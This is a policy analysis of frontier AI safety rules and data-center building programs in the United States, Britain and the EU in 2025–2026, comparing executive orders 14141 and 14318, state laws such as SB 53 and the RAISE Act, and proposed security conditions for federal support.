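California and New York adopted safety laws for frontier models after the Senate vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, about a week after Order 14365. New York's legislature had voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

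| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same companies |
| Safety plan | The developer must publish one and follow it | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
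| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Neither law requires official approval before release, so both are much weaker than the licensing that senators discussed in 2023. But they use the same computing threshold as Biden's Order 14110, restore some of the reporting requirements that Trump ended in January 2025, and add public disclosure and fines.

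The funding threats did not stop either law. They may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but there would be little evidence of that. The two laws could become targets because they depend on disclosure, and Order 14365 is aimed partly at disclosure rules that the administration considers unconstitutional. The proposed federal disclosure standard would threaten them more directly than the loss of broadband grants would.

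### The case for one national rule

Order 14365 gives three reasons for a national rule: fifty sets of requirements are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some states make developers build ideological bias into their models; and some state laws in effect regulate companies beyond the state's borders. Supporters can add that a developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state may set terms for people who cannot vote there. The federal government can also judge a model using classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no state can match.

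The argument about expertise is strong for frontier safety, but the argument about start-ups is not, since the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the two laws are already similar. The start-up argument applies better to laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions. The argument for one national rule supports preemption only if there is a national rule, and the 2025 moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them.

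Two proposals in 2026 were meant to fill that gap. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year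 preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Senate negotiators' September draft would also override state AI laws, but it would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Both offer federal safety regulation in return for preemption, whereas the moratorium offered infrastructure money. State laws probably helped bring about that change, because a company that already has to comply with rules in California has more reason to accept a federal statute than one that faces no rules.

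## Did the push to build cause the retreat from safety rules?

In January 2025 the federal government ended its only binding duties on frontier AI developers, and it has promoted data centers ever since. The two policies could go together without one causing the other. For example, a president who dislikes regulation in general would want both faster permits and fewer duties on developers. Displacement has at least four rivals as an explanation, and each leads to different expectations:

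| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| The building agenda displaced safety rules | Rules weaken after the agenda takes hold, officials give construction as the reason, and AI risk stays off the agenda while building has priority |
| The new president already wanted to deregulate | AI rules fall early, along with rules on unrelated subjects |
| Rivalry with China | Presidents of either party drop rules that slow American developers and restrict what China can buy |
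| Developers lobbied against rules as such | Companies fight rules that have nothing to do with construction, and did so before the building push |
| Few voters demanded a safety law | Safety bills fail under both parties, while bills on harms that anger the public pass |

### What the dates rule out

President Trump revoked Order 14110 six months before the AI Action Plan appeared. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the push to build displaced safety rules, because that push began before the plan. On the day he revoked the order, Trump also declared a national energy emergency, partly because new technology would need so much power. The next day he hosted the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture, at the White House. He could therefore have revoked the order partly to make construction easier.

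Trump's promise to revoke Biden's AI order is harder to attribute to the push to build. He made it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, and also pledged to stop the use of AI to censor Americans. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform and claimed that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Neither his promise nor the platform's passage on AI mentioned data centers.

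Six days before Trump took office, Biden issued Order 14141, which offered federal sites for data centers on terms that included safety duties. Trump left it in force until July 2025. If he had mainly wanted to free construction from safety duties, it would have been the obvious order to revoke first.

A general wish to deregulate fits these facts much better. The order that ended Order 14110 also cancelled nearly 80 other Biden orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to AI. Eleven days later Trump told agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one they proposed, a stricter version of a two-for-one policy from his first term. A general wish to deregulate explains less well why the same administration took two AI models off the market in June 2026.

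### China, lobbying and public demand

Rivalry with China helps explain why Biden and Trump both signed orders to speed up data center construction, but not why only Biden attached safety duties, since his administration worried about China too. Trump also did not always put the rivalry first. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

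China also regulates its own developers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out when the Action Plan appeared that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with the European Union's rules, or even some of China's. The race with China probably made officials more willing to believe that any rule was too burdensome, but it did not force them to choose between competing and regulating.

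Developers were fighting safety rules before building data centers became a national priority. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers guard against catastrophic harm from their most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The debate was mostly about liability, open models and whether companies would leave the state, and had little to do with permits or power lines.

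After that, lobbying and building became harder to separate. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House one set of proposals for the Action Plan that asked for both relief from state AI laws and help with energy and data centers. The plan included versions of both. Construction also gives companies more reason to lobby, because a developer that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centers loses more for each month that a rule delays a model. But Anthropic, which was also buying large amounts of computing power, endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025.

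Weak public demand best explains why safety bills failed in a Democratic-controlled Senate in the years before Trump returned to office. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, but there is little sign that any member of Congress feared losing a seat over the issue. Congress could act when the harm was vivid. It passed the Take It Down Act within months of Trump's return, while the White House was already promoting data centers.

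### Britain: growth zones and a missing bill

Britain is a useful comparison because its government promised both a frontier AI law and a data-center program. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Jones (2026) recalls in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The same sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed that ban in 2025, but ministers have still not introduced the bill on powerful models.

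The UK government began its building program on January 13, 2025, when it accepted nearly all the recommendations of a plan by the investor Matt Clifford. Its formal response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), announced AI Growth Zones, where data centers would get better access to power and help with planning approval. The first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, was to start with a 100-megawatt data center that could grow to 500 megawatts.

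In the same document, ministers promised to consult on a law about "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models, and to put Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute a month later) on a statutory footing. They said the law would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth", so at that point they were presenting safety legislation as good for growth. But Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth", and Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) reports that the government itself acknowledged the plan focused less on safety.

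About six weeks later, news emerged that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. It would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. The bill was already late, even though the timing makes it look as if the push to build displaced it. Ministers had originally meant to publish it before Christmas, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*.

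The reported reasons also had more to do with relations with the United States than with construction. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. A commentary from Queen Mary University of London, *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, says media accounts linked the delay to a wider effort to avoid American tariffs. Ministers were also wary of discouraging AI investment, especially by American companies. Some of that money would have gone into data centers, so the wish to build may have contributed. However, these accounts rely largely on anonymous sources.

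In June 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, delayed the AI regulation bill by at least another year in favor of a wider law that would also deal with copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. Asked about the timetable in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government does not speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

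The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the UK government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. It did include the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*. When members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation that July, a minister cited this bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That comes close to substitution, but the bill was about growth and testing, not building data centers.

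British ministers rarely said in public that they needed lighter safety rules to build. In June 2026, one accepted the Lords' point that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a large investment in British computing power in a speech the same month. He also described removing AI's guardrails completely as a choice to "ignore the consequences" (City AM, *Starmer*).

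Narayan used Britain's lack of data centers as an argument against a bill. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he told the Labour Party's 2026 conference the country did not have the energy or computing capacity to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control. He added that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train. If Narayan's argument about capacity is right, Britain will need a safety law more as its growth zones fill with data centers.

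Shortly before Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer, he did not treat AI as a priority, according to the journalist Rowland Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. But on November 30, 2026, Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes the issue as urgent because AI companies might be close to systems that improve themselves without human direction, and because hackers had apparently used AI in a recent attack on the welfare ministry. The AI Security Institute had also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

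Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" by November 2027 and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On December 6 his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). Reynolds rejected compulsory outside testing before release, arguing that Britain depends on American models and should not make them harder to get, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The worry was realistic, because the American export control of June 2026 had cut British users off from Anthropic's newest models.

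A lack of public demand does not explain the continuing delay. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that low awareness limited support for action in 2024, but that polls now put support for regulation as high as 89 percent. Ritchie is campaigning for a law and quotes the highest figure, but even if support were much lower, legislation would still lag behind public opinion.

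The British government may also gain some powers without an AI bill. In October it proposed a clause in its cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Dependence on the United States explains Britain's delays better than its own data-center program does. This makes Britain an imperfect test of the American case, because American decisions influenced British ones.

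### The European Union: delay with the frontier rules intact

The European Union already had a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act of 2024, when it began its own building program. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 9, 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It also aimed to at least triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years. The plan included a section on simplifying regulation, so the Commission linked building and regulation more openly than British ministers did. At that stage, simplification mostly meant helping companies comply, for example through an AI Act help desk.

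In July 2025 dozens of European firms, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, and a European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But on November 19 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for "high-risk" AI by more than a year, as Euronews (2025) reported. The United States was also pressing for looser rules. Trump had called the EU's fines on technology companies "a form of taxation", according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

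The official reasons for the delay were not about construction. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the delay was also meant to reduce the regulatory burden and fix acknowledged problems with implementing the law.

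The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into products have until August 2, 2028. "High-risk" covers uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans. These uses can do real harm, but not the kind that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and the amending law did not postpone them.

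The EU also added rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office gained a larger enforcement role.

The EU is also building large data centers but has not dropped its frontier safety rules, so building them does not require governments to do so. The EU's building program is much smaller than America's, so the pressure to drop the rules may have been weaker. But the legal form of the rules probably mattered more. Trump could end an executive order in a day, and British ministers could delay a promised bill by doing nothing. The Commission needed eight months and a new law to postpone duties already in a statute, and that process gave legislators a chance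 to add new ones.

### How risk returned to Washington in 2026

AI risk returned to the White House's agenda in April 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The displacement theory predicts that the issue would stay off the agenda while construction had priority. By October, as Breese recounts, there had also been reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, saying that AI companies were failing to "act responsibly".

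The building program had no visible setbacks as a result. Trump kept backing data centers, and the permitting law's charges on them were a response to anger about electricity bills. The federal government could evidently attend to dangerous models and construction at the same time.

When officials turned to AI risk in 2026, they relied on voluntary agreements and temporary export controls and did not bring back binding rules. A lasting dislike of regulation can explain that choice, but a lack of attention cannot, because they were paying attention.

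### Rating the three kinds of displacement

**The evidence does not support the claim that the push to build crowded out safety legislation.** Senators kept holding hearings on AI's harms and introducing safety bills after the push began, and in September 2026 Congress canceled voting days it could have spent on one of them. The busy session after the midterms may be an exception, but no safety bill was close to passing then.

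The evidence partly supports the claim that the push to build led to the repeal or blocking of safety rules. The push probably did not cause the most important repeal, that of Executive Order 14110. The attempts to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws are better evidence, because they explicitly tied infrastructure funding to deregulation. But the funding was a means of stopping state regulation. Republicans also tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which suggests they would have used whatever bill was available. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws despite these efforts.

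The replacement of Order 14141 is the strongest evidence that the push to build caused the retreat from safety rules. Trump removed the order's safety duties through a new order whose stated purpose was faster construction. But he might have objected to the duties as regulation and dropped them even if they didn't slow construction.

**The evidence supports substitution only in a weak sense.** In September 2026 the Senate voted on electricity costs when it might have voted on AI safety instead. No one has shown that the vote reduced support for safety legislation, or that negotiators gave up a safety provision to get the permitting law.

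Without the building agenda, Trump would very probably still have revoked Order 14110, and Congress would probably still have passed no safety law. The agenda gave opponents of regulation an extra argument and, through the broadband program, leverage. It may have most affected the terms on which the government offered land and other help to data-center developers, since a president with no construction program would have had little reason to rewrite them.

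## What safety conditions did the first federal data-center order contain, and why did they end?

Executive Order 14141 offered developers federal land and faster permits for AI data centers. In return, developers would have to protect their models from theft and let the government evaluate those models. President Biden signed the order on January 14, 2025, and President Trump revoked it on July 23. The Energy Department apparently never leased a site under the order, so no developer on the department's land had to meet the conditions.

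### The offer

The offer covered land for "frontier AI data centers". *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the official text of the order, defines these as data centers that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in either performance or the computing resources used to develop it. Because the definition had no fixed threshold, it would have kept up with progress in AI, but officials would have had to judge which proposals qualified.

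The timetable was tight:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The Defense and Energy Departments each identify at least three suitable sites, if possible |
| March 31, 2025 | They invite proposals, with at most 30 days to apply |
| June 30, 2025 | They announce the winners and finish the framework for leases |
| End of 2025 | Target for issuing all construction permits |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction |
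| December 31, 2027 | Target for running at full capacity |

Developers would own what they built on the leased land, but they would pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of new power lines, the agencies' environmental reviews and the eventual dismantling of the site. In return, the government mainly offered faster approvals. Agencies would prioritize these projects' permits and assign staff to them, and the Defense Department would carry out one broad environmental review of AI data centers that later reviews could build on.

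The order addressed safety before any lease was signed. Applicants were to describe the frontier training they planned and their security measures, including who would have access to the site. The departments would then compare proposals on at least 16 criteria. One was safety and security, and another was whether the company's management structures supported sound governance. The rest included financing, energy efficiency, labor standards and construction experience. None of the criteria set a minimum, so a company with mediocre security could still have won a lease because its finances were strong.

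### What the lease would require

Section 4(h) listed ten terms for the leases, four of which dealt mainly with the security and risks of AI models.

Term (iv) required developers to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security to protect everything developed, used or stored at the site, explicitly including model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute would choose suitable existing standards, and the AI Safety Institute would write further guidelines for frontier training.

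Under term (v), the owner or operator of the data center had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national-security and other significant risks. It would cover any model developed, modified, run or stored at the federal site, including models trained elsewhere, regardless of how much computing power was used to develop them. Order 14110 had called for developers to share the results of their own tests, but this term gave government experts a way to examine the models directly.

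Term (vi) required developers to report who was financing the site and the models running there, as far as officials needed this to judge security risks. Developers also had to limit the involvement of anyone the secretary of defense or energy considered a security concern.

Term (vii) covered both safety and access. Developers would work with the government to regularly assess their models' implications for national security. They would also commit to giving the government access to those models for national-security uses, on terms at least as good as market rates.

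The other six terms covered construction dates, costs, power, chips and access for small firms. The power term was probably the most demanding. It required a developer to obtain enough new clean generation to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour, from sources that could deliver power to the site. A solar farm that produced as much electricity over a year as the data center used would not satisfy the term on its own, because it would produce nothing at night. The developer would have to add batteries or a source such as geothermal or nuclear power.

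Developers also had to buy an appropriate share of their most advanced chips from American factories, as far as practicable, or plan how to make such chips usable in their data centers. They had to explore further sources of clean energy and plan to offer some spare computing power to start-ups.

Section 4(i) was the order's most conventional security provision. It gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware at its sites, with an annual review and penalties for violations. The Energy Department would impose essentially the same requirements as far as the law allowed.

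### If an evaluation went badly

A developer that had won an Energy Department site in June 2025 would have signed a lease with the department and a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute. Suppose that in 2028, with the data center running, the institute tested a new model and found that it could help an amateur produce a biological weapon.

The institute could tell the developer about the result and suggest fixes. Officials could warn other agencies, prepare defenses and return to the problem at the next national-security assessment, but the order would not let them stop the release. It set no minimum score and did not require an evaluation to finish before release. A developer that cooperated with the test would have met its obligation under term (v), whatever the result.

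Evicting the developer would be difficult too, since a bad result would not by itself breach the lease. Eviction would also achieve little, because the developer could copy the weights to another data center and release the model from there.

A developer that refused any evaluation would be in a weaker position, because it would be breaking a promise it had made in exchange for land. The government's options would then depend on the lease's remedies, which the order left to the two departments. The departments could perhaps have negotiated a right to delay a release, since the order did not forbid extra terms. But companies could build elsewhere, and few would have accepted such a clause just for a faster permit.

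The government would have had more control over investors and hardware than over the models. It could have made a developer limit a suspect investor's role or penalized the developer for poor hardware security, but it could only have evaluated a dangerous model. Those evaluations could still have been very useful, because the lease would have required the developer to cooperate for as long as the data center operated.

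### Gaps in the conditions

The order gave the departments a lot of discretion. They had to require the ten terms only as far as their legal powers allowed, and only if doing so was compatible with national defense and security or the public good. Energy or defense officials who believed evaluations would hurt American developers could have cited that qualification to leave the evaluations out. Nobody outside the government could have sued to restore them, because the order created no enforceable rights.

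The safety terms also did not apply to private land, although several of the order's other measures helped developers there. For example, agencies had to assign staff to AI infrastructure permits nationwide, and the Army Corps of Engineers had to look for general permits that could cover data-center construction. A developer that disliked the safety terms could turn down federal land and still benefit from these measures, with no duty to protect weights or allow evaluations.

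Another weakness was that the company training a model might not have to sign the memorandum with the AI Safety Institute. The order allowed different companies to own a data center, operate it and work there, but only an owner or operator had to sign. A developer that rented the computers would be bound only if the company it rented from or the government passed the duty on. The security standards avoided this problem because they covered all model weights at the site, regardless of who owned them.

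### Why the conditions ended

The order told the institute to draw on security guidelines written under Order 14110, but Trump revoked that earlier order within a week, on January 20. He left Order 14141 itself in force for six months, but the Energy Department fell behind its timetable. In April 2025 it was still asking companies for information about possible sites, when it should already have been taking proposals. It had chosen no winners by the June 30 deadline.

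That delay may have mattered as much as the revocation, because revoking an executive order does not normally cancel contracts that agencies have signed under it. If the departments had signed leases on time, the safety terms could have stayed in force for those sites unless both sides agreed to change them.

Section 4 of Order 14318 revoked Order 14141 in a single sentence and gave no reason. The White House fact sheet on the new order described the old terms as diversity and climate requirements. The climate label fits the rule on clean power. The word "diversity" appears only once in Order 14141, in a passage about the geology of geothermal sites, but the White House may have meant its provisions on labor standards, small firms and consultation with communities. Neither label fits the terms on protecting model weights, evaluating models or reporting investors.

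The fact sheet therefore does little to explain why officials dropped those terms. They may have considered model evaluations and decided against them, or they may have been so focused on the climate terms that they gave the rest little attention. Speed would have been a good reason to drop the clean-power term, since a developer would have had to secure new generation before its data center could open. It is a much weaker reason to drop evaluations, which would mostly have happened once the data center was running. The investor checks fall in between, because they could have complicated financing.

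Order 14318 includes several of its predecessor's construction measures, such as the use of federal land and new exemptions from environmental review, so the White House could also have kept the safety terms and dropped the others. By putting security and clean-power terms in the same order, the Biden administration made it easy for a president who opposed its climate policy to discard both.

### The two orders compared

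The new order, as printed in the Federal Register, has no equivalent of most of the old lease terms:

| Subject | Order 14141 (January 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Which data centers count | Those able to train a frontier model | Those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI |
| Choosing developers | Competition with at least 16 criteria, including security | Competition on military bases; elsewhere, consultation with industry and the Commerce Department |
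| Protection of model weights | Required by the lease | None |
| Evaluation of models | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Reporting, with limits on security grounds | None |
| National-security assessments | Recurring | None |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power rule; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment can qualify for support |
| Costs | Developer pays all of them | Federal loans, grants and tax incentives possible |
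| Chips | An appropriate share from American factories, or a plan to use them | No purchasing rule; chip factories can qualify for support |
| Construction date | Target of January 1, 2026 | None |

Order 14318 mentions security in a few places. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which mainly concern the base's own safety. Agencies must also ensure that any financial support they identify is consistent with national security. They could read that as a reason to ask about a developer's defenses against theft, but the order doesn't direct them to.

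The Commerce Department's role may be more important. The Energy and Interior Departments must consult it about which developers may use the departments' land. Commerce also houses CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, so officials could ask CAISI about a developer before approving it. The order does not require this, and a private conversation between officials would give a developer no clear standard to meet.

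### The Energy Department's sites since the revocation

The day after the revocation, the Energy Department named four sites for a first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It invited applications for the Idaho site on September 8, 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) calls this the first such solicitation under Trump. The Biden administration had six days to act on Order 14141, so the department almost certainly held no competition and signed no lease under it. The Defense Department's record is less clear, though its hardware regulations were not due until January 2026, almost six months after the order ended.

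*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), written for clients of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the Idaho offer as a lease in three stages. A developer would have 6 to 18 months to plan and obtain permits, one or two years to build, and at least ten years to operate. It would pay the costs itself, and the department would look favorably on projects that included new nuclear power. One stated aim was "secure" computing infrastructure. The lawyers mention no requirement to protect model weights or submit models for testing. Applicants could propose sharing computing power or collaborating with the department in other ways, so a company could offer evaluations if it wanted to.

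At Paducah, the Department of Energy judged offers on technological readiness, finances, and plans for obtaining permits and meeting other regulatory requirements, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*. In July 2026 it chose the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, while the energy company NextEra would build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and large batteries. The terms announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) cover power, costs and jobs. The campus will occupy about 785 acres of leased land, and the partners expect to finish construction in 2031, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026).

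Amentum, an engineering contractor, was chosen for Savannah River and is negotiating to build a one-gigawatt data center there. The data center would generate its own power, first from natural gas and later from nuclear energy. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, runs the competition. Any agreement must pass "safety and security evaluations" (NNSA, 2026). Because the site handles nuclear material, these evaluations are more likely to cover the facility than an AI model's abilities.

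The department has dropped Oak Ridge for now. It had offered two parcels there, one including 83 acres of a national historical park where a plant once enriched uranium for atomic bombs. The department received proposals by its December 2025 deadline but later rejected them, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said in August 2026 that the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio.

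Thirteen months after Trump removed the safety and clean-power terms, the department was still finalizing its two leading leases. Order 14141's timetable was probably unrealistic, and its conditions might have caused further delay. But the projects have been slow without those conditions, apparently because companies have to arrange power, financing and permits for very large sites, some of which still need cleaning up.

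The old term on costs has the clearest successor. The Department of Energy says the Paducah and Savannah River projects are consistent with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data centers are supposed to cover their own power costs. At Portsmouth, the developer has agreed to pay for grid infrastructure and faster cleanup of the site, according to a department fact sheet. The current administration is therefore willing to ask for something in return for federal land. Its announcements mention no duty to protect model weights or allow evaluations, though the leases may contain security clauses that officials have not publicized.

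### How the old terms would have worked at Portsmouth

Portsmouth would have been a good test of Order 14141. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt data-center development there, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would lease about eight gigawatts of computing capacity from SB Energy for 20 years, partly for "frontier training". The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028.

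OpenAI promised to report every year on local hiring, community investment, water and energy, but its announcement contains no commitment on testing models. Its models may still be tested under the company's existing voluntary agreement with CAISI, but OpenAI could withdraw from that agreement without putting its computing capacity in Ohio at risk.

The old terms would have been hard to apply here. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, so it would have signed the memorandum on evaluations, but OpenAI, its tenant, develops the models. For the evaluations to work, the government would have had to insist that SB Energy put the same duty in OpenAI's lease.

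The campus also spans federal and private land. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reports that SB Energy's state permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land with room for multiple data centers and power plants. In a federal permitting notice, SB Energy describes the complex as next to the Energy Department's site. It was unclear in August whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on federal land. If they are not, even a strict condition in the federal lease might not cover the models OpenAI trains in them.

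## What safety conditions could be attached to support for data centers?

Since President Biden issued Executive Order 14141 in January 2025, several organizations have proposed other terms for supporting data centers. Two national-security proposals would require developers to protect their models from theft. The AI Now Institute, which opposes most data-center construction, wants strict penalties, but its proposed conditions do not cover AI models. Anthropic asked for land, permits and power and did not offer to take on any safety obligations in return.

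### Fast power in return for security

The most detailed plan comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It wants the government to create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build computing clusters that use at least 5 gigawatts each. That was about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters when IFP published the plan in early 2025. The zones could include federal land, the sites of retiring coal plants, and areas suited to nuclear or geothermal power.

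The government would help mainly through the Defense Production Act. Officials could make suppliers prioritize orders for gas turbines and transformers, and lend money for new power plants. The act allows some of this lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks officials might use that clause to waive environmental reviews or override local zoning, though it acknowledges that waiving reviews would break with current practice.

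In return, the companies that build, run and use the clusters would have to defend them against the most capable attackers, such as hackers working for the Chinese government. IFP would start from existing federal standards, including the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest security baseline for cloud services. It concedes that these standards would not fully protect an AI data center, so agencies would also stage practice attacks, screen employees with sensitive access, and help protect equipment shipments.

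IFP argues that the market rewards security too little. The public suffers if a foreign government steals a powerful model, but a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals. Faster access to electricity could make up for the cost. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by IFP's Tim Fist for rebuilding.tech, says this exchange would make security spending "a sensible commercial decision". That works only if the offer attracts nearly all the leading developers. Otherwise, those outside the zones would avoid the cost, and spies could target them instead.

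AI companies' security fell far short of what was needed when the idea of such conditions took shape. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. No AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs. Protection against a government's hackers requires level four or five.

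The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national-security think tank, gave the Energy Department similar but less specific advice in May 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* urged the department to develop security controls that go beyond "baseline compliance with commercial standards". The department would ask companies for ideas on stopping sophisticated attackers, and could invite those that built on its land to do joint research. CNAS also wanted clear guidance on environmental reviews, so that developers could predict how long the reviews would take.

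Unlike Order 14141, neither IFP's conditions nor CNAS's summary includes a requirement to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Good security keeps a dangerous model from being stolen, but it doesn't stop the developer from selling access to it.

### Strict penalties without duties on models

The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls on Congress to attach conditions to every kind of federal support for data centers, including tax breaks and faster permits. A company that broke a condition would automatically have to repay support in proportion to the breach. Agencies would have to check compliance against independent evidence, such as audited utility bills, rather than take a company's word for it. Repeat offenders would repay with interest and lose access to future support. Limits on support would apply to the parent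 company and all its subsidiaries together, so a company could not avoid them by creating a new subsidiary for each project.

The duties concern power, jobs, taxes and transparency. Data centers would pay the full cost of serving them, run on renewable energy at all hours, and report their water and energy use every month. Executives of the companies involved could earn no more than $5 million a year until Congress or regulators had put strong public protections in place. None of the duties involves testing models or protecting their weights.

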